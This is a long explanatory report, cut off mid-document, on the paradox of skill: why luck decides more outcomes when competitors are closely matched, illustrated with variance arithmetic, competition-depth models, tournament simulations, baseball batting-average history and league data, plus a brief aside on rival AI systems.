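# The paradox of skill: why luck decides more when competitors are nearly equal, and whether this would hold for rival AI systems

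## What is the paradox of skill?

The paradox of skill is the observation that luck can decide more of a contest's results as the competitors get better. This happens because competitors who improve also tend to become more alike in ability, and when they are nearly equal, small accidents decide who wins. The argument grew out of a puzzle about baseball. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin generalized it in *The Success Equation* (2012), applying it to business and investing as well as sport.

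The puzzle is that no regular player in the American League or the National League reached .400 in the eight decades after Ted Williams hit .406 for the Boston Red Sox in 1941. A batting average is hits divided by official at bats, so .406 means roughly four hits in every ten attempts. Williams had 185 hits in 456 at bats, and Shermer points out in *Evolution Up Against a Wall* (1996) that three fewer hits would have left him at .399. The claim covers only those two leagues because MLB, which runs them, now also counts the Negro Leagues, where Black players competed under segregation. The highest average in MLB's record book is Josh Gibson's .466 in 1943, from a much shorter schedule.

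### Gould's answer

Fans had long argued either that the old hitters were greater men or that the game had become harder for hitters, with fresh relief pitchers, new kinds of pitch, bigger fielding gloves, night games and long flights. The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a different explanation in *Losing the Edge*, an essay in *Vanity Fair* in March 1983, and worked it out at length in *Full House* (1996).

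He had little patience with the complaint about travel, since modern players fly and sleep in air conditioning, while their predecessors took trains and sweated through August in St Louis. He took better pitching and fielding more seriously, because both had improved. But if they had improved faster than hitting, everybody's batting average should have fallen, and the average for regular players stayed near .260 for most of the century. Rule-makers helped to keep it there by, for instance, lowering the pitcher's mound and shrinking the target area for 1969, after a season in which pitchers dominated. Typical hitters were doing as well as ever against typical pitchers, and only the very high averages had disappeared.

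Gould treated .400 hitting as the top end of the whole range of batting averages, rather than as a separate thing that had disappeared. If the range narrows around a fixed mean, the top end disappears without anyone getting worse. The bottom end should disappear too, and his counts showed both ends moving closer to the mean.

He explained this by a limit to human ability, which he called the "right wall". A few exceptional hitters have always been close to it, but in baseball's early decades most other players were far from it, and the exceptional hitters benefited. Willie Keeler could hit .432 in 1897 by placing the ball where nobody was, because fielders had not yet worked out where to stand. As everyone improved, the average player moved closer to the wall while the best had almost no room left to improve, so the gap between them shrank. On this view, the best modern hitters are at least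 as good as those of Williams's generation but face better opposition.

Gould had to infer that hitters improved in absolute terms, because a batting average measures hitters against pitchers and stays the same if both improve together. He argued from activities that have a fixed standard. Running times fell for decades, and fielders came ever closer to a perfect score, handling every ball without error. The inference seems sound to me only as far as general improvement goes, since no comparable standard shows where the limit of hitting ability is or how close Keeler was to it.

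### Mauboussin's generalisation

Gould's explanation does not involve luck. Mauboussin added it, but he still called the paradox Gould's idea in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton in early 2013. There he stated it as a rule for any activity that combines skill and luck: "as skill improves, luck becomes more important in determining outcomes". He pictures each result as the sum of two numbers, one drawn from a jar of skill and one from a jar of luck. In the passage that Hedge Fund Alpha reprints, he says Williams's .406 required a number far above average from both jars.

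Mauboussin calls something luck if it happens to a person or an organisation, it can be good or bad, and one could reasonably have expected a different outcome. In an example from his own career, recounted in Fortune (2013), he noticed a football team's logo on an executive's waste bin at a job interview, spent the fifteen minutes talking about football, and got the job over the other interviewers' objections. He also defines luck more briefly as whatever lies outside one's control. People who say "make your own luck" are recommending effort, which Mauboussin counts as skill.

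The test of control is hard to apply when a player has an off day. *Ludometrics* (2018), a study of luck in games, lists unpredictable swings in a player's own performance as a type of luck, along with the luck in choices opponents make simultaneously without seeing each other's. This report also counts an off day as luck, even though one can object that it is the player's own doing, because nobody chooses to have one and it would not recur reliably if the match were replayed.

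### The terms in one example

Suppose five neighbours run the same five-kilometre course every Saturday. A runner's **skill** is their usual time, the one they would tend to repeat under the same conditions. Some Saturdays a runner has to wait at a level crossing or slips on a wet corner. These events are **luck**, and the variation they cause around the runner's usual time is **noise**.

The **standard deviation** measures how far the numbers in a set typically lie from their average, and the **variance** is the standard deviation squared. The **spread of skill** is the standard deviation of the neighbours' usual times. When luck affects good and bad runners alike, the variance of the results equals the variance of skill plus the variance of noise. The **luck share** is the fraction of the results' variance that comes from noise, and a contest is **luck-dominated** when that fraction exceeds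 one half. The **skill ceiling** is the best performance anyone could reach on the course, presumably a time not far below the twelve and a half minutes or so that the world's fastest runners need for the distance.

Let the noise have a standard deviation of one minute throughout, and change only the runners:

| The five runners | Usual times (minutes) | Variance of skill | Variance of noise | Luck share |
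|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| All two minutes faster | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Faster and closer together | 20, 20.5, 21, 21.5, 22 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Slower and closer together | 34, 34.5, 35, 35.5, 36 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

### Level, spread and luck

Statements of the paradox tend to conflate three claims: the level of skill rises, the spread of skill narrows, and luck decides more. Mauboussin's wording in Porchlight Books' *The Paradox of Skill* (2012) leaves out the second: "Greater skill doesn't decrease the dependence on luck, it increases it." But in the example of the neighbours, luck's share depends on the spread of skill rather than its level. It stays the same when all five improve by two minutes, but rises to two thirds when they become more closely matched, whether they have become faster or slower.

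Luck therefore decides more when differences in skill narrow, and a rising level of skill matters only when it narrows them. It often does, but it doesn't have to, since the best runner might train hardest and pull further ahead. Valuentum, an investment-research firm critical of Mauboussin, points out that competitors might also become more alike by getting worse. A later formulation avoids this problem. In *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) describe skill that is "high but uniform among competitors", and imagine two excellent tennis players of identical ability whose results against each other look random. Two beginners of identical ability would produce results just as random, because the randomness comes from the uniformity of skill rather than its level.

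When the spread of skill narrows, it follows arithmetically that luck accounts for a larger share of the variation in results, provided the effect of luck doesn't shrink as fast as the spread. If neighbours who race each other learn the train timetable and stop getting caught at the crossing, they remove some of the luck along with the differences between them, and luck's share could rise or fall. Luck's share can also grow without any more accidents happening. The wait at the crossing still lasts a minute, but it now changes the finishing order because the runners are seconds apart.

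Mauboussin's example of the men's Olympic marathon shows how easily these claims can be confused. In his figures, reported by Advisor Perspectives (2012), the winning time fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, and the gap between the winner and the runner in twentieth place fell from 40 minutes to 9. Some of that narrowing may only reflect a larger field, since twentieth out of a hundred is a better placing than twentieth out of thirty. The figures also don't measure luck, which would require knowing how much the same runner's time varies from one race to the next, and whether this variation has shrunk too.

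*Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) provides better evidence that closeness produces upsets. The two physicists fitted a statistical model to many records of who beat whom in sports, games, and human and animal hierarchies. The model separates the "depth" of a competition, roughly the number of distinct levels of ability between top and bottom, from an extra element of chance that lets even a clear underdog win. (They use "luck" only for that extra element, which is narrower than its meaning here.) Sports and games were shallow, and in most of them this alone explained the upsets. Social hierarchies were deep, but the underdog often still had some chance. An upset in sport therefore usually suggests that the competitors were closer in ability than people thought.

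### What narrows the spread

The neighbours' spread in skill narrowed even though none of them came near a skill ceiling. At least three causes other than Gould's wall can narrow the spread.

Wider recruitment is one cause of the narrower range of skill. In 1900 the United States had 76 million people, and the major leagues admitted only white men. By 1990 it had 249 million, and clubs hired players of every colour and from other countries. With so many candidates, a club can fill every position with someone close to the best available. Shared methods also narrow the range, by spreading each discovery to everyone. Gould mentions that the Philadelphia club of 1896 tried a left-hander at shortstop, an awkward position for left-handers, for 73 games with dismal results. Players in those years were still finding out what worked, and once they knew, they copied it. Gould saw the same pattern in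 the fossil record, where he counts more than twenty early groups of echinoderms, the relatives of starfish, against five today. Excluding weak entrants narrows the range only from below. Early clubs would employ a man who fielded well but could not hit, which later clubs had no need to do.

A ceiling on performance narrows the range of skill from the top. Shermer gives the example of a bicycle race across the United States, which he rode in and later directed. In the race's first decade, the record fell from twelve days and three hours to just under eight days. It then did not improve for five years, while half the riders routinely beat the earlier records. The leaders seem to have reached a limit while the rest of the field caught up, though a plateau shows a limit only for the methods of the day. Pole vaulters, for example, got past a plateau when fibreglass poles arrived.

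Mauboussin also bases his practical advice on how widely skill varies. He tells people to look for fields where ability still differs widely, and underdogs to complicate the game, as David did against Goliath by taking off his armour and using a sling.

The paradox of skill may also apply to rival AI systems. Differences between them would narrow as they approached a common limit in some activity, and shared methods could narrow those differences long before any system reached the limit. Whether luck would then decide the winner depends on how much noise the contest contains and whether a more capable competitor can remove it.

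## Why does a narrower spread of skill give luck a larger share?

The luck share rose in the example of the neighbours because their usual times drew closer together while the noise stayed the same. The calculation adds two variances, and it is valid when skill and luck are independent:

Var(result) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

luck share = Var(luck) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck))

Independence here means that competitors' luck is unrelated to their skill. It would fail if the fastest Saturday runners set off first and always got over the level crossing before the train. The more skilled runners would then also have better luck, so the results would vary more than the equation predicts, and the extra variance could not be attributed to skill or luck alone.

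If skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, both variances are 100, and luck's share of the total variance is 50%. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 5, its variance drops to 25. The variance of luck is still 100, so luck's share rises to 100/125, or 80%. The results also move closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 14.1 points to 11.2.

The luck share also limits prediction. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) models success as a function of skill plus uncorrelated noise, and measures the role of skill by how much of the variance in success disappears once you know everyone's skill. At a luck share of 80%, a forecaster who knew every competitor's skill exactly could explain only a fifth of the variance in results.

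In practice nobody observes skill and luck separately. Mauboussin's method, described in *Ludometrics*, estimates luck's share by calculating how much teams' win rates would vary if a coin toss decided every game, then dividing that variance by the actual one. If each team plays n games, the coin-toss variance is 0.25/n, which over 100 games gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Luck's share is then 25% if the actual win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 69% if it is 6 points.

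*Ludometrics* objects that this method confuses skill with the strength of a team's schedule, since a team that happens to meet strong opponents will have a lower win rate. It also points out that any measure of luck depends on who is playing, since every game will look like a game of luck among players of very similar skill.

### Two rivals

With only two competitors, it is more natural to ask how often the better one wins. Call the gap in skill d, and suppose that each rival's performance varies around their usual level with a standard deviation of σ, following a bell curve and independently of the other's. The difference between their results then averages d. Its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of the two rivals' noise add up. The better one wins whenever the difference is positive, which gives

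P(better one wins) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. With σ at 10, a gap of 10 points gives the better rival a 76% chance, a gap of 5 gives 64%, and a gap of 1 gives 53%.

In the formula, the odds depend only on the skill gap and the noise. Raising both rivals' skills equally, from 60 and 50 to 160 and 150, doesn't change their chances. An accident that affects both equally, such as rain that slows two runners by a minute each, also cancels out. When the gap is small, halving it roughly halves the better competitor's advantage over even odds. Competitors whose gap is small compared with the noise of a single contest are **near-peers**, and one contest between them is poor evidence of which is better.

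### Close opponents and pure chance

In the two-rival formula, a large enough gap in skill makes the better competitor almost certain to win. That is plausible for chess but not for a game with dice, where even a perfect player can lose. Jerdee and Newman fitted a model to records of wins and losses that has one number for upsets due to a small skill gap and another for upsets due to chance, which can happen however large the gap is.

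They start from the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies chess's Elo ratings. Each competitor has a score, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. That chance rises along an S-shaped curve much like Φ, from near zero for a much weaker competitor, through one half for equals, to near one for a much stronger competitor.

Jerdee and Newman next scale the scores so that two competitors picked at random are typically one unit apart. They then multiply the difference between two competitors' scores by a number β, the depth of competition, which measures how much a typical gap affects the result. At β = 1, the stronger of a typical pair wins 73% of the time. They call a gap of that size one "level" of skill, so β is the number of levels between typical opponents. William Robertie, a world backgammon champion, had proposed much the same unit in 1980.

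The last step adds a luck parameter, α. With probability α a coin toss decides the game, and otherwise the skill curve does:

P(win) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

If a coin toss decides a fraction α of games and skill decides the rest, even an infinitely better player loses with probability α/2. Roulette would have an α of 1, and chess might have an α of 0.

Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to 15 data sets. The estimates of β and α below are theirs, and the last column is calculated by putting those estimates into the formula with a gap of one unit. In the school friendships, a pupil "wins" when another pupil names them as a friend and they don't name that pupil back. In the two hiring networks, a department wins when another department hires one of its doctoral graduates.

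| Contest | β | α | Stronger of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| Video game (*Super Smash Bros. Melee*) | 1.77 | 0.07 | 83% |
| School friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
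| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Hiring by business schools | 4.36 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Vervet monkeys | 6.01 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Baboons | 13.19 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Sparrows | 22.92 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

Jerdee and Newman suspect that sports and games are shallower than social hierarchies, such as those of hyenas, because people prefer to play and watch matches between fairly even opponents and arrange their competitions accordingly.

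β depends on which competitors and matches are included, as well as on the game. Soccer comes out deeper than basketball here, but the soccer matches are internationals, in which some of the world's strongest teams meet some of its weakest, while the basketball teams all belong to one elite league. Jerdee and Newman note that a tournament restricted to world-class chess players would have a small β, although chess as a whole has many levels. They also left out draws, which made up 10–30% of the matches in the chess and soccer data and are presumably more common between close opponents.

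The estimates of α are much less certain for the sports and games than for the hierarchies, because in a shallow contest a high α has almost the same effect on results as a low β. For example, when opponents are half a unit apart, the stronger one wins 62% of the time both in a contest with α = 0 and β = 1 and in one with α = 0.5 and β = 2. When they are three units apart, the stronger one wins 95% of the time in the first contest and 75% in the second. The difference shows only between badly mismatched opponents, who are rare in shallow contests. A fair amount of pure chance in the sports therefore remains possible, although the data give a precise estimate of how predictable the matches are overall.

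The paradox of skill concerns a fall in β. The formula multiplies the gap by β, so halving every gap between competitors has the same effect as halving β, without changing α. A field of chess grandmasters will produce many upsets even though chess uses no dice, but an infinitely better player who joined them would still win every game. If the organisers settled every fifth game by a coin toss, α would be 0.2, and that player would lose one game in ten. *Dear IOC*, a paper on the governance of esports, similarly compares a coin-tossing competition with an athletics competition. Both can be perfectly balanced, but in athletics the balance comes mostly from the athletes being about equally good. A competitor can overcome a low β by pulling further ahead, but doing so doesn't reduce α.

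### The length of the contest

Competitors can also reduce luck's influence by playing more games. A player who wins 55% of single games against an opponent wins a best-of-seven series about 61% of the time, a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. This happens because the better player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the random variation in the lead grows only with the square root of the number of games.

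Halving the advantage therefore quadruples the number of games needed for the same confidence. A player who wins 52.5% of single games needs about 400 of them, rather than 100, to finish ahead 84% of the time. A player who wins 51% needs about 2,500.

The variance equation gives the same answer for a whole field. Averaging each competitor's results over n contests divides the variance of luck by n. In the earlier example, halving the spread of skill raised the luck share from 50% to 80%. If the organisers then rank competitors by their average result over four contests instead of by a single result, the variance of luck falls from 100 to 25, and the luck share returns to 50%.

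Luck's share therefore depends on the format as well as on the game and its players. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes "deca-chess", a hypothetical match of repeated chess games, which favours the better player more than a single game does, although it requires the same knowledge and strategy. *Beyond Chance?* likewise finds that whether skill outweighs chance in online poker depends on how many hands count as the game.

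These calculations assume that each game starts level and that the better player's advantage stays constant. If winning one game makes the next easier to win, playing more games may preserve the effects of early luck instead of averaging them out. Some contests also happen only once, so there are no later games to average out the luck.

### The number of entrants

Adding entrants can make luck decide who comes first even when the overall spread of skill stays the same. The economist Robert Frank showed this in *Success and Luck* (2016) by simulating tournaments. He gave every entrant a random score for skill and another for luck, then combined them, weighting skill at 98% and luck at 2%. According to Financial Advisor's *Why Luck Plays a Big Role in Making You Rich*, the most skilled entrant won only 22% of the time in a field of 1,000, and 6% of the time in a field of 100,000.

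Frank explains the mechanism in *Don't Tell Your Friends They're Lucky* (Nautilus, 2017). When a contest has many entrants, many of them will be near the top of the skill scale, barely behind the best. The most skilled entrant is, on average, no luckier than the others. Someone close behind will have been much luckier, and that person usually wins.

A 2% weight for luck in the total score gives it far less than 2% of the variance across the whole field. If skill and luck scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, skill contributes up to 98 points to the total and luck up to 2. Variances depend on the squares of those ranges, so luck's share is about 0.04%. But the ten most skilled of 1,000 entrants typically have skill scores within about one point of each other, and among those ten luck's share is about 80%. The same variance equation gives both shares, and luck's is larger in the contest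 for first place because the contenders' skill varies far less than the whole field's.

The same thing happens when there are several places to fill. R-bloggers' *The Success Paradox* (2022) rebuilds a simulation by the science channel Veritasium, based on the astronaut class that NASA recruited in 2017 from more than 18,300 applicants. When luck counts for 5% of the overall score, only 1.6 of the 11 successful applicants, on average, would have got in on skill alone, and the successful applicants' luck scores are about 95 out of 100.

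The strength of the effect depends heavily on whether skill has an upper limit. If each entrant has one skill score and one luck score, both spread evenly from 0 to 100, the most skilled entrant would win about 28% of the time among 1,000 entrants and 3% among 100,000 under Frank's weights. Frank's own figures differ somewhat but show the same pattern. If skill instead follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation and no upper limit, high scores are rarer and further apart, and the best of 100,000 entrants is typically about six points ahead of the second. Luck worth at most two points would seldom close that gap, so the most skilled entrant would win more than nine times in ten. R-bloggers also finds that luck matters less when skill is normally distributed. Frank's result is therefore strongest for activities in which many people perform close to a limit, and much weaker where the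 best can be far ahead of the rest.

Luck can matter more in a knockout, where the winner has to survive every round. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulates large knockout tournaments, with luck scored from 0 to 1. Most of the winners had luck scores above 0.75 in more than half of their rounds. They were also very talented, though some players who lost in the late rounds were more talented. One bad round is enough to eliminate a player, and the survivors are increasingly close in skill, so extra rounds do not average luck out as extra games in a series do.

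Selection before a contest gives luck a larger share in the result, just as selection during it does. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1977 model by March in which success is an unreliable sign of merit because competitive selection has left only highly skilled people in the running. If a firm promotes its best people at every stage, luck should count most in the final choice between them.

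### When noise shrinks too

A narrower spread of skill gives luck a larger share only if noise shrinks by a smaller proportion than the spread does. The table starts with a standard deviation of 10 for both skill and noise, then halves the spread of skill and shrinks the noise by different amounts. The last column is for two rivals whose difference in skill equals the standard deviation of skill.

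| Spread of skill | Noise | Luck share | Better of two rivals wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 10 | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 3 | 26% | 88% |

In the fourth row, noise has shrunk as fast as the spread of skill, so luck matters exactly as much as it did at the start. In the last row, noise has shrunk faster than the spread of skill, so the better competitor wins more often than at the start, even though the competitors are twice as close in skill.

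Noise could well shrink as competitors improve, because part of it is their own random errors. Practice makes a tennis player's serve more reliable as well as better on average. *How Much Is Winning a Matter of Luck?*, a study of basketball, hypothesizes that luck plays a smaller part in the women's game than in the men's, partly because the women's teams are less evenly matched, which means a wider spread of skill, and partly because women are about 3% more consistent at free throws, which means less noise.

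When errors strike independently and everyone's error rate falls in the same proportion, the spread of skill shrinks faster than the noise, so luck's share rises. If two basketball players take 100 free throws each, and one misses 50 on average and the other 40, the better shooter wins about 92% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Now suppose both improve until they miss a tenth as often, 5 shots and 4. The average gap between them falls from ten shots to one, but the random variation in each player's score falls only from about 5 shots to about 2, because the variation in a count of rare events falls roughly with the square root of the average. The better shooter now wins about 63% of the time.

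Other noise doesn't come from competitors' errors. Suppose the original noise, with a standard deviation of 10, combined outside accidents with a standard deviation of 6 and players' own errors with one of 8 (the variances, 36 and 64, add up to 100). If training cuts both the spread of skill and the errors to a tenth, the outside accidents remain, and luck's share rises from 50% to 97%. Without the outside accidents, luck's share would have been 39% both before and after the training. As long as competitors cannot eliminate all the noise, luck's share will approach 100% as their differences in skill approach zero, however few mistakes they make.

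## Has luck come to decide more in sport?

Baseball is the best sport for testing the paradox because its records go back to the 1870s and the variation due to luck is easy to calculate, since a batting average is the share of successes in a known number of attempts. Gould showed that batting averages had drawn closer together, but he did not work out how much of the remaining spread was luck.

### The narrowing of batting averages

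In his 1983 essay, Gould took the five highest and five lowest batting averages among regular players in each league each year, and measured how far they were from the league average. In the nineteenth century, the top five were 91 points above it (a point is .001). That gap shrank to 81 points from 1901 to 1930 and 69 points over the next five decades. The bottom five also moved closer to the average, from 71 points below it in the earliest decade to about 35, but their gap widened again to between 40 and 50 points in the 1970s.

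The league batting average was steady in the long run but varied between decades. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005), a University of Connecticut working paper, gives averages of .259 for 1876–1890, .288 for the 1920s and .259 for the 1980s. The high league average in the 1920s clearly helped the seven hitters who reached .400 that decade, so Gould compared two decades of the American League with nearly equal averages, .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60. Eddie Collins hit .348 in 1912 and finished fifth, but only three batting champions beat .348 in all of 1951–60.

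Gould later switched to the standard deviation of all regular players' batting averages, which fell quickly in the early years and began to level off around 1940. Dan Fox of Baseball Prospectus extended the series to 2006 and found some further decline after the 1970s. He divided each season's standard deviation by its average so that heavy-hitting seasons would not distort the trend. By his figures, a .400 average was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. On a bell curve, a regular player would reach .400 in about one of every 290 player-seasons in the 1920s and one of every 29,000 in the 1990s. At those rates, sixteen clubs with eight regular hitters each would produce four or five .400 seasons in the 1920s, not far from the actual seven, and almost certainly none in the 1990s.

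More recent data suggest that the narrowing has stopped. Albert's *Batting Average* (2023) extended Gould's graph to modern seasons and found that the standard deviation has been roughly constant in recent years. High averages have still become rarer. Between 40 and 50 players a season hit .300 in the 1990s, but only 14 did in 2018. This seems to be because the overall average has fallen, from .266 in the 1990s to .252 in 2019, an explanation that Gould rejected for the earlier period. Batters now strike out far more often. According to FanGraphs' *Toppling Ted*, 81% of plate appearances ended with a ball in play in 1919, compared with 63% in 2019.

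### Does the explanation fit other evidence?

If batting averages converged because the whole game matured, other measures of performance should have converged too. Leonard (1995) used this as a test in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, since Gould had relied on only one measure. The evidence from other measures is mixed. Fox found that slugging percentage, which gives extra weight to long hits, also varied less over the last three decades of his data, and that teams' winning percentages had converged. But Albert found that the spread in on-base percentage, which also counts walks, was low in the 1980s, higher around 2000 and low again later.

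Individual hitters can also still far outperform a closely matched field. Alter (2025), in *Using Z-Scores to Measure Player Performance*, compared hitters with the regulars of their own league and season, through 2024. The most extreme performance on any of his nine measures came recently, in 2004, when Barry Bonds's on-base average of .609 was more than six standard deviations above the league's. Gould's limit on human ability should make such a season rare, but not impossible.

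Miceli attributes the narrowing to the exclusion of weak players through better scouting, the minor leagues and college baseball, although he presents a model and does not test it. In the model, excluding weak players lowers the highest batting averages too, because a batting average measures a player against the opposition. If abilities are spread evenly from 50 to 100 and batting averages are proportional to ability, with the average player hitting .260, the best player hits .347. If clubs then stop employing anyone below 70, average ability rises from 75 to 85 and the best player hits only .306, though his ability is unchanged.

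The model implies that adding teams should bring extreme averages back, because clubs then have to hire weaker players. Gould expected the same after the two leagues grew from sixteen teams to twenty-four in the 1960s. To his surprise, he found it only among the weakest regulars, who fell further behind in the 1970s. Perhaps the supply of good players was growing fast enough to fill most of the new places.

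League averages cannot show whether the level of skill rose while the spread narrowed. *Bridging Different Eras in Sports* (Berry, Reese and Larkey, 1999) compares eras by linking them through players whose careers overlap. Babe Ruth never faced a modern pitcher, but he played against men who later played against younger men, and so on to the present. Baseball Prospectus reports a similar comparison by Nate Silver. On a scale where the difficulty of the 1975 American League is 1, difficulty rises from 0.846 for the 1927 American League to 1.167 for the 2005 National League.

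Fox adds a check that does not depend on overlapping careers. Clubs choose pitchers for their pitching, so pitchers' hitting should have changed little and can serve as a rough fixed standard for other players' hitting. Since 1871 pitchers have hit steadily worse relative to other players, but after about 1946 the decline slowed to less than half its earlier rate. This fits a level of skill that, much like the narrowing of the spread, changed quickly at first and then more slowly as it rose.

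### How much of a batting average is luck?

Suppose a hitter has a .260 chance of a hit in every at bat. Over 500 at bats, chance alone gives his average a standard deviation of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 500), or about .020. In roughly one season out of three, he will finish above .280 or below .240 even though his skill hasn't changed. Subtracting the variance due to chance, 0.000385, from the observed variance of batting averages leaves the variance of skill.

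The observed spread follows from FanGraphs' figures. Ted Williams's .406 in 1941 was 4.46 standard deviations above an average of .262, so one standard deviation was about .032. In 2019, a hitter 4.46 standard deviations above the average of .252 would have hit .370, so one standard deviation was about .026. The other rows below apply the same division to the season's best hitter, but they are rougher because they use Miceli's league average for the decade.

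| Season | Standard deviation of batting averages | Standard deviation of skill | Luck share at 500 at bats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | .039 | .034 | 25% |
| 1924 | .033 | .027 | 35% |
| **1941** | **.032** | **.026** | **37%** |
| 1957 | .031 | .024 | 39% |
| 1977 | .027 | .018 | 54% |
| 1999 | .027 | .019 | 52% |
| **2019** | **.026** | **.018** | **55%** |

Between 1941 and 2019 the spread of batting skill fell by about 30%, while the chance variation in batting averages hardly changed. That variation depends almost entirely on the league average and the number of at bats, and neither changed much. Baseball fits the paradox so well because hitters and pitchers improved together, which kept the average hitter near .260 and left every at bat about as uncertain as before.

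The trend is more certain than the percentages. FanGraphs does not state how many at bats a player needed to be included, and if the typical player had 400 instead of 500, luck's share would be 46% in 1941 and 69% in 2019. The percentages also depend on which players are included. Alter counts only hitters who would have qualified for the batting title under today's rule, and puts Williams's .406 at 3.76 standard deviations above the league average. That implies a wider spread in 1941 and a luck share of only about a quarter. The calculation also counts differences between ballparks as skill, which slightly understates luck's share.

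A separate estimate is close to the modern figures. Albert (2004), in *A Batting Average*, fitted a model to the 2003 season in which each player has a true probability of getting a hit, and a number K measures how alike those probabilities are. In this model, luck's share of the variance for players with n at bats is K / (K + n). His K for batting averages was 475, so luck accounts for 49% of the variance at 500 at bats and 83% at 100. Albert later wrote in STATS (2005), a magazine for students, that most of the variation in batting averages comes from chance, which is fair for his sample because it included everyone with at least 100 at bats. For full-time players, luck accounts for about half, so whether it now accounts for most of the variation depends on which players are counted.

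Other statistics about the same players contain much less luck. For strikeout rates, K was only 45, which gives a luck share of 8% at 500 at bats. Players' strikeout rates in 2002 and 2003 had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.36 for their batting averages. So modern hitters differ a great deal in how often they strike out, but much less in how often they get a hit.

The same calculation can also estimate how much skill and luck contributed to Williams's .406 average, which Mauboussin claims required both. Williams finished 144 points above the average. Based on the 1941 figures in the table and his 456 at bats, the best estimate is that about 88 of those points came from skill and 56 from luck, which would make him a .350 hitter that year. This assumes that true ability follows a bell curve, which is probably not quite right. Albert found that real batting averages include more extreme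 values than a bell curve allows, so skill may explain more of Williams's lead than this estimate suggests. For 2018, even a model that allows for more extreme values identifies only 3 true .300 hitters among the 14 who hit .300.

### Whole leagues

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, made a comparison like Mauboussin's, between real teams and coin-tossing ones, for 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, handball and soccer in 84 countries. Their coefficient is

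φ = (observed variance − variance expected from equal teams) / observed variance

which is one minus the luck share. Their equal teams are not quite coin-tossers, since they keep the sport's usual home advantage and its draws. In Brazil's top soccer league, for instance, the home side wins half of the matches and the away side a quarter. With three points for a win and one for a draw, twenty equal teams would finish a 38-match season with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The league's φ is around 0.63, so luck accounts for 37% of the variance and the actual standard deviation must be about 13 points. In England's Premier League luck's share is about 23%, and in Spain's Primera División about 20%.

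For the NBA, Aoki and colleagues report a φ always above 0.95, which is hard to believe. Over 82 games, that would require a standard deviation of 20 wins, and about a third of the teams would win more than 61 games or fewer than 21. A standard deviation of 12 or 13 wins is closer to what the league's tables show, and would put luck's share at about 13%, still lower than in the three soccer leagues.

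A high φ can come from a few exceptional teams. To see how many, Aoki and colleagues removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated, and repeated this until they could no longer distinguish the results from those of equal teams. In Spain they had to remove 3.2 of the 20 teams on average. Real Madrid was among them in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. In the NBA they had to remove between 17 and 25 of the 30 teams. Luck probably decides much of the order in the middle of the Spanish table, though the remaining teams may still differ in skill, because small differences are hard to detect in one season.

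Aoki and colleagues attribute the differences between sports to the number of scoring events. Soccer matches in their data average 2.62 goals, so one deflected shot can decide the result, while a basketball game has so many scoring chances that luck tends to even out. No basketball season had results compatible with equally skilled teams, but 7% of soccer seasons and 18% of handball seasons did. Handball doesn't fit the explanation well, because teams usually score more than twenty goals each. Its teams may be more evenly matched, or its shorter seasons may make skill harder to detect.

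The coefficient can also fall below zero, which would imply that luck explains more than all of the variation, an impossibility. In Algeria's 2014–15 soccer season it was −1.93, which means that teams finished with only about a third of the variance that equal teams would produce by chance. Something must have pulled the teams together, and Aoki and colleagues mention collusion or another offsetting process as possibilities.

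### How often the better team wins

Luck affects the result of a single game much more than a season record, which averages over many games. Aoki and colleagues estimate that the weaker team wins 36% of NBA games overall, 45% at home and 27% away. They also cite an earlier model in which the weaker team wins about 45% of games in soccer and baseball and about 35% in basketball and American football.

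Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2018), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, compared the four major North American leagues using betting odds to estimate each team's strength. Odds reflect what was known before a game, so a lucky result in that game doesn't affect them. Basketball had the widest spread of talent, while hockey and baseball games were the most random. The better team wins a best-of-seven series in the NBA about four times in five. To match that, American football would need a best-of-11 series, hockey a best-of-51 and baseball a best-of-75.

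If every pairing is equally uneven, those lengths imply that the better team wins about 65% of single games in basketball, 62% in American football, 56% in hockey and 55% in baseball. The basketball and baseball figures are close to Aoki and colleagues' estimates. Baseball's long season compensates for its small edge per game, but its championship still depends on short series, in which an edge of five percentage points has little effect on who wins.

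Such comparisons show how sports differ, but they cannot show that luck's role has grown within any one sport. The coefficients that Aoki and colleagues calculated for the NBA and the three soccer leagues stayed roughly level from 2007 to 2016.

### The 100-metre sprint

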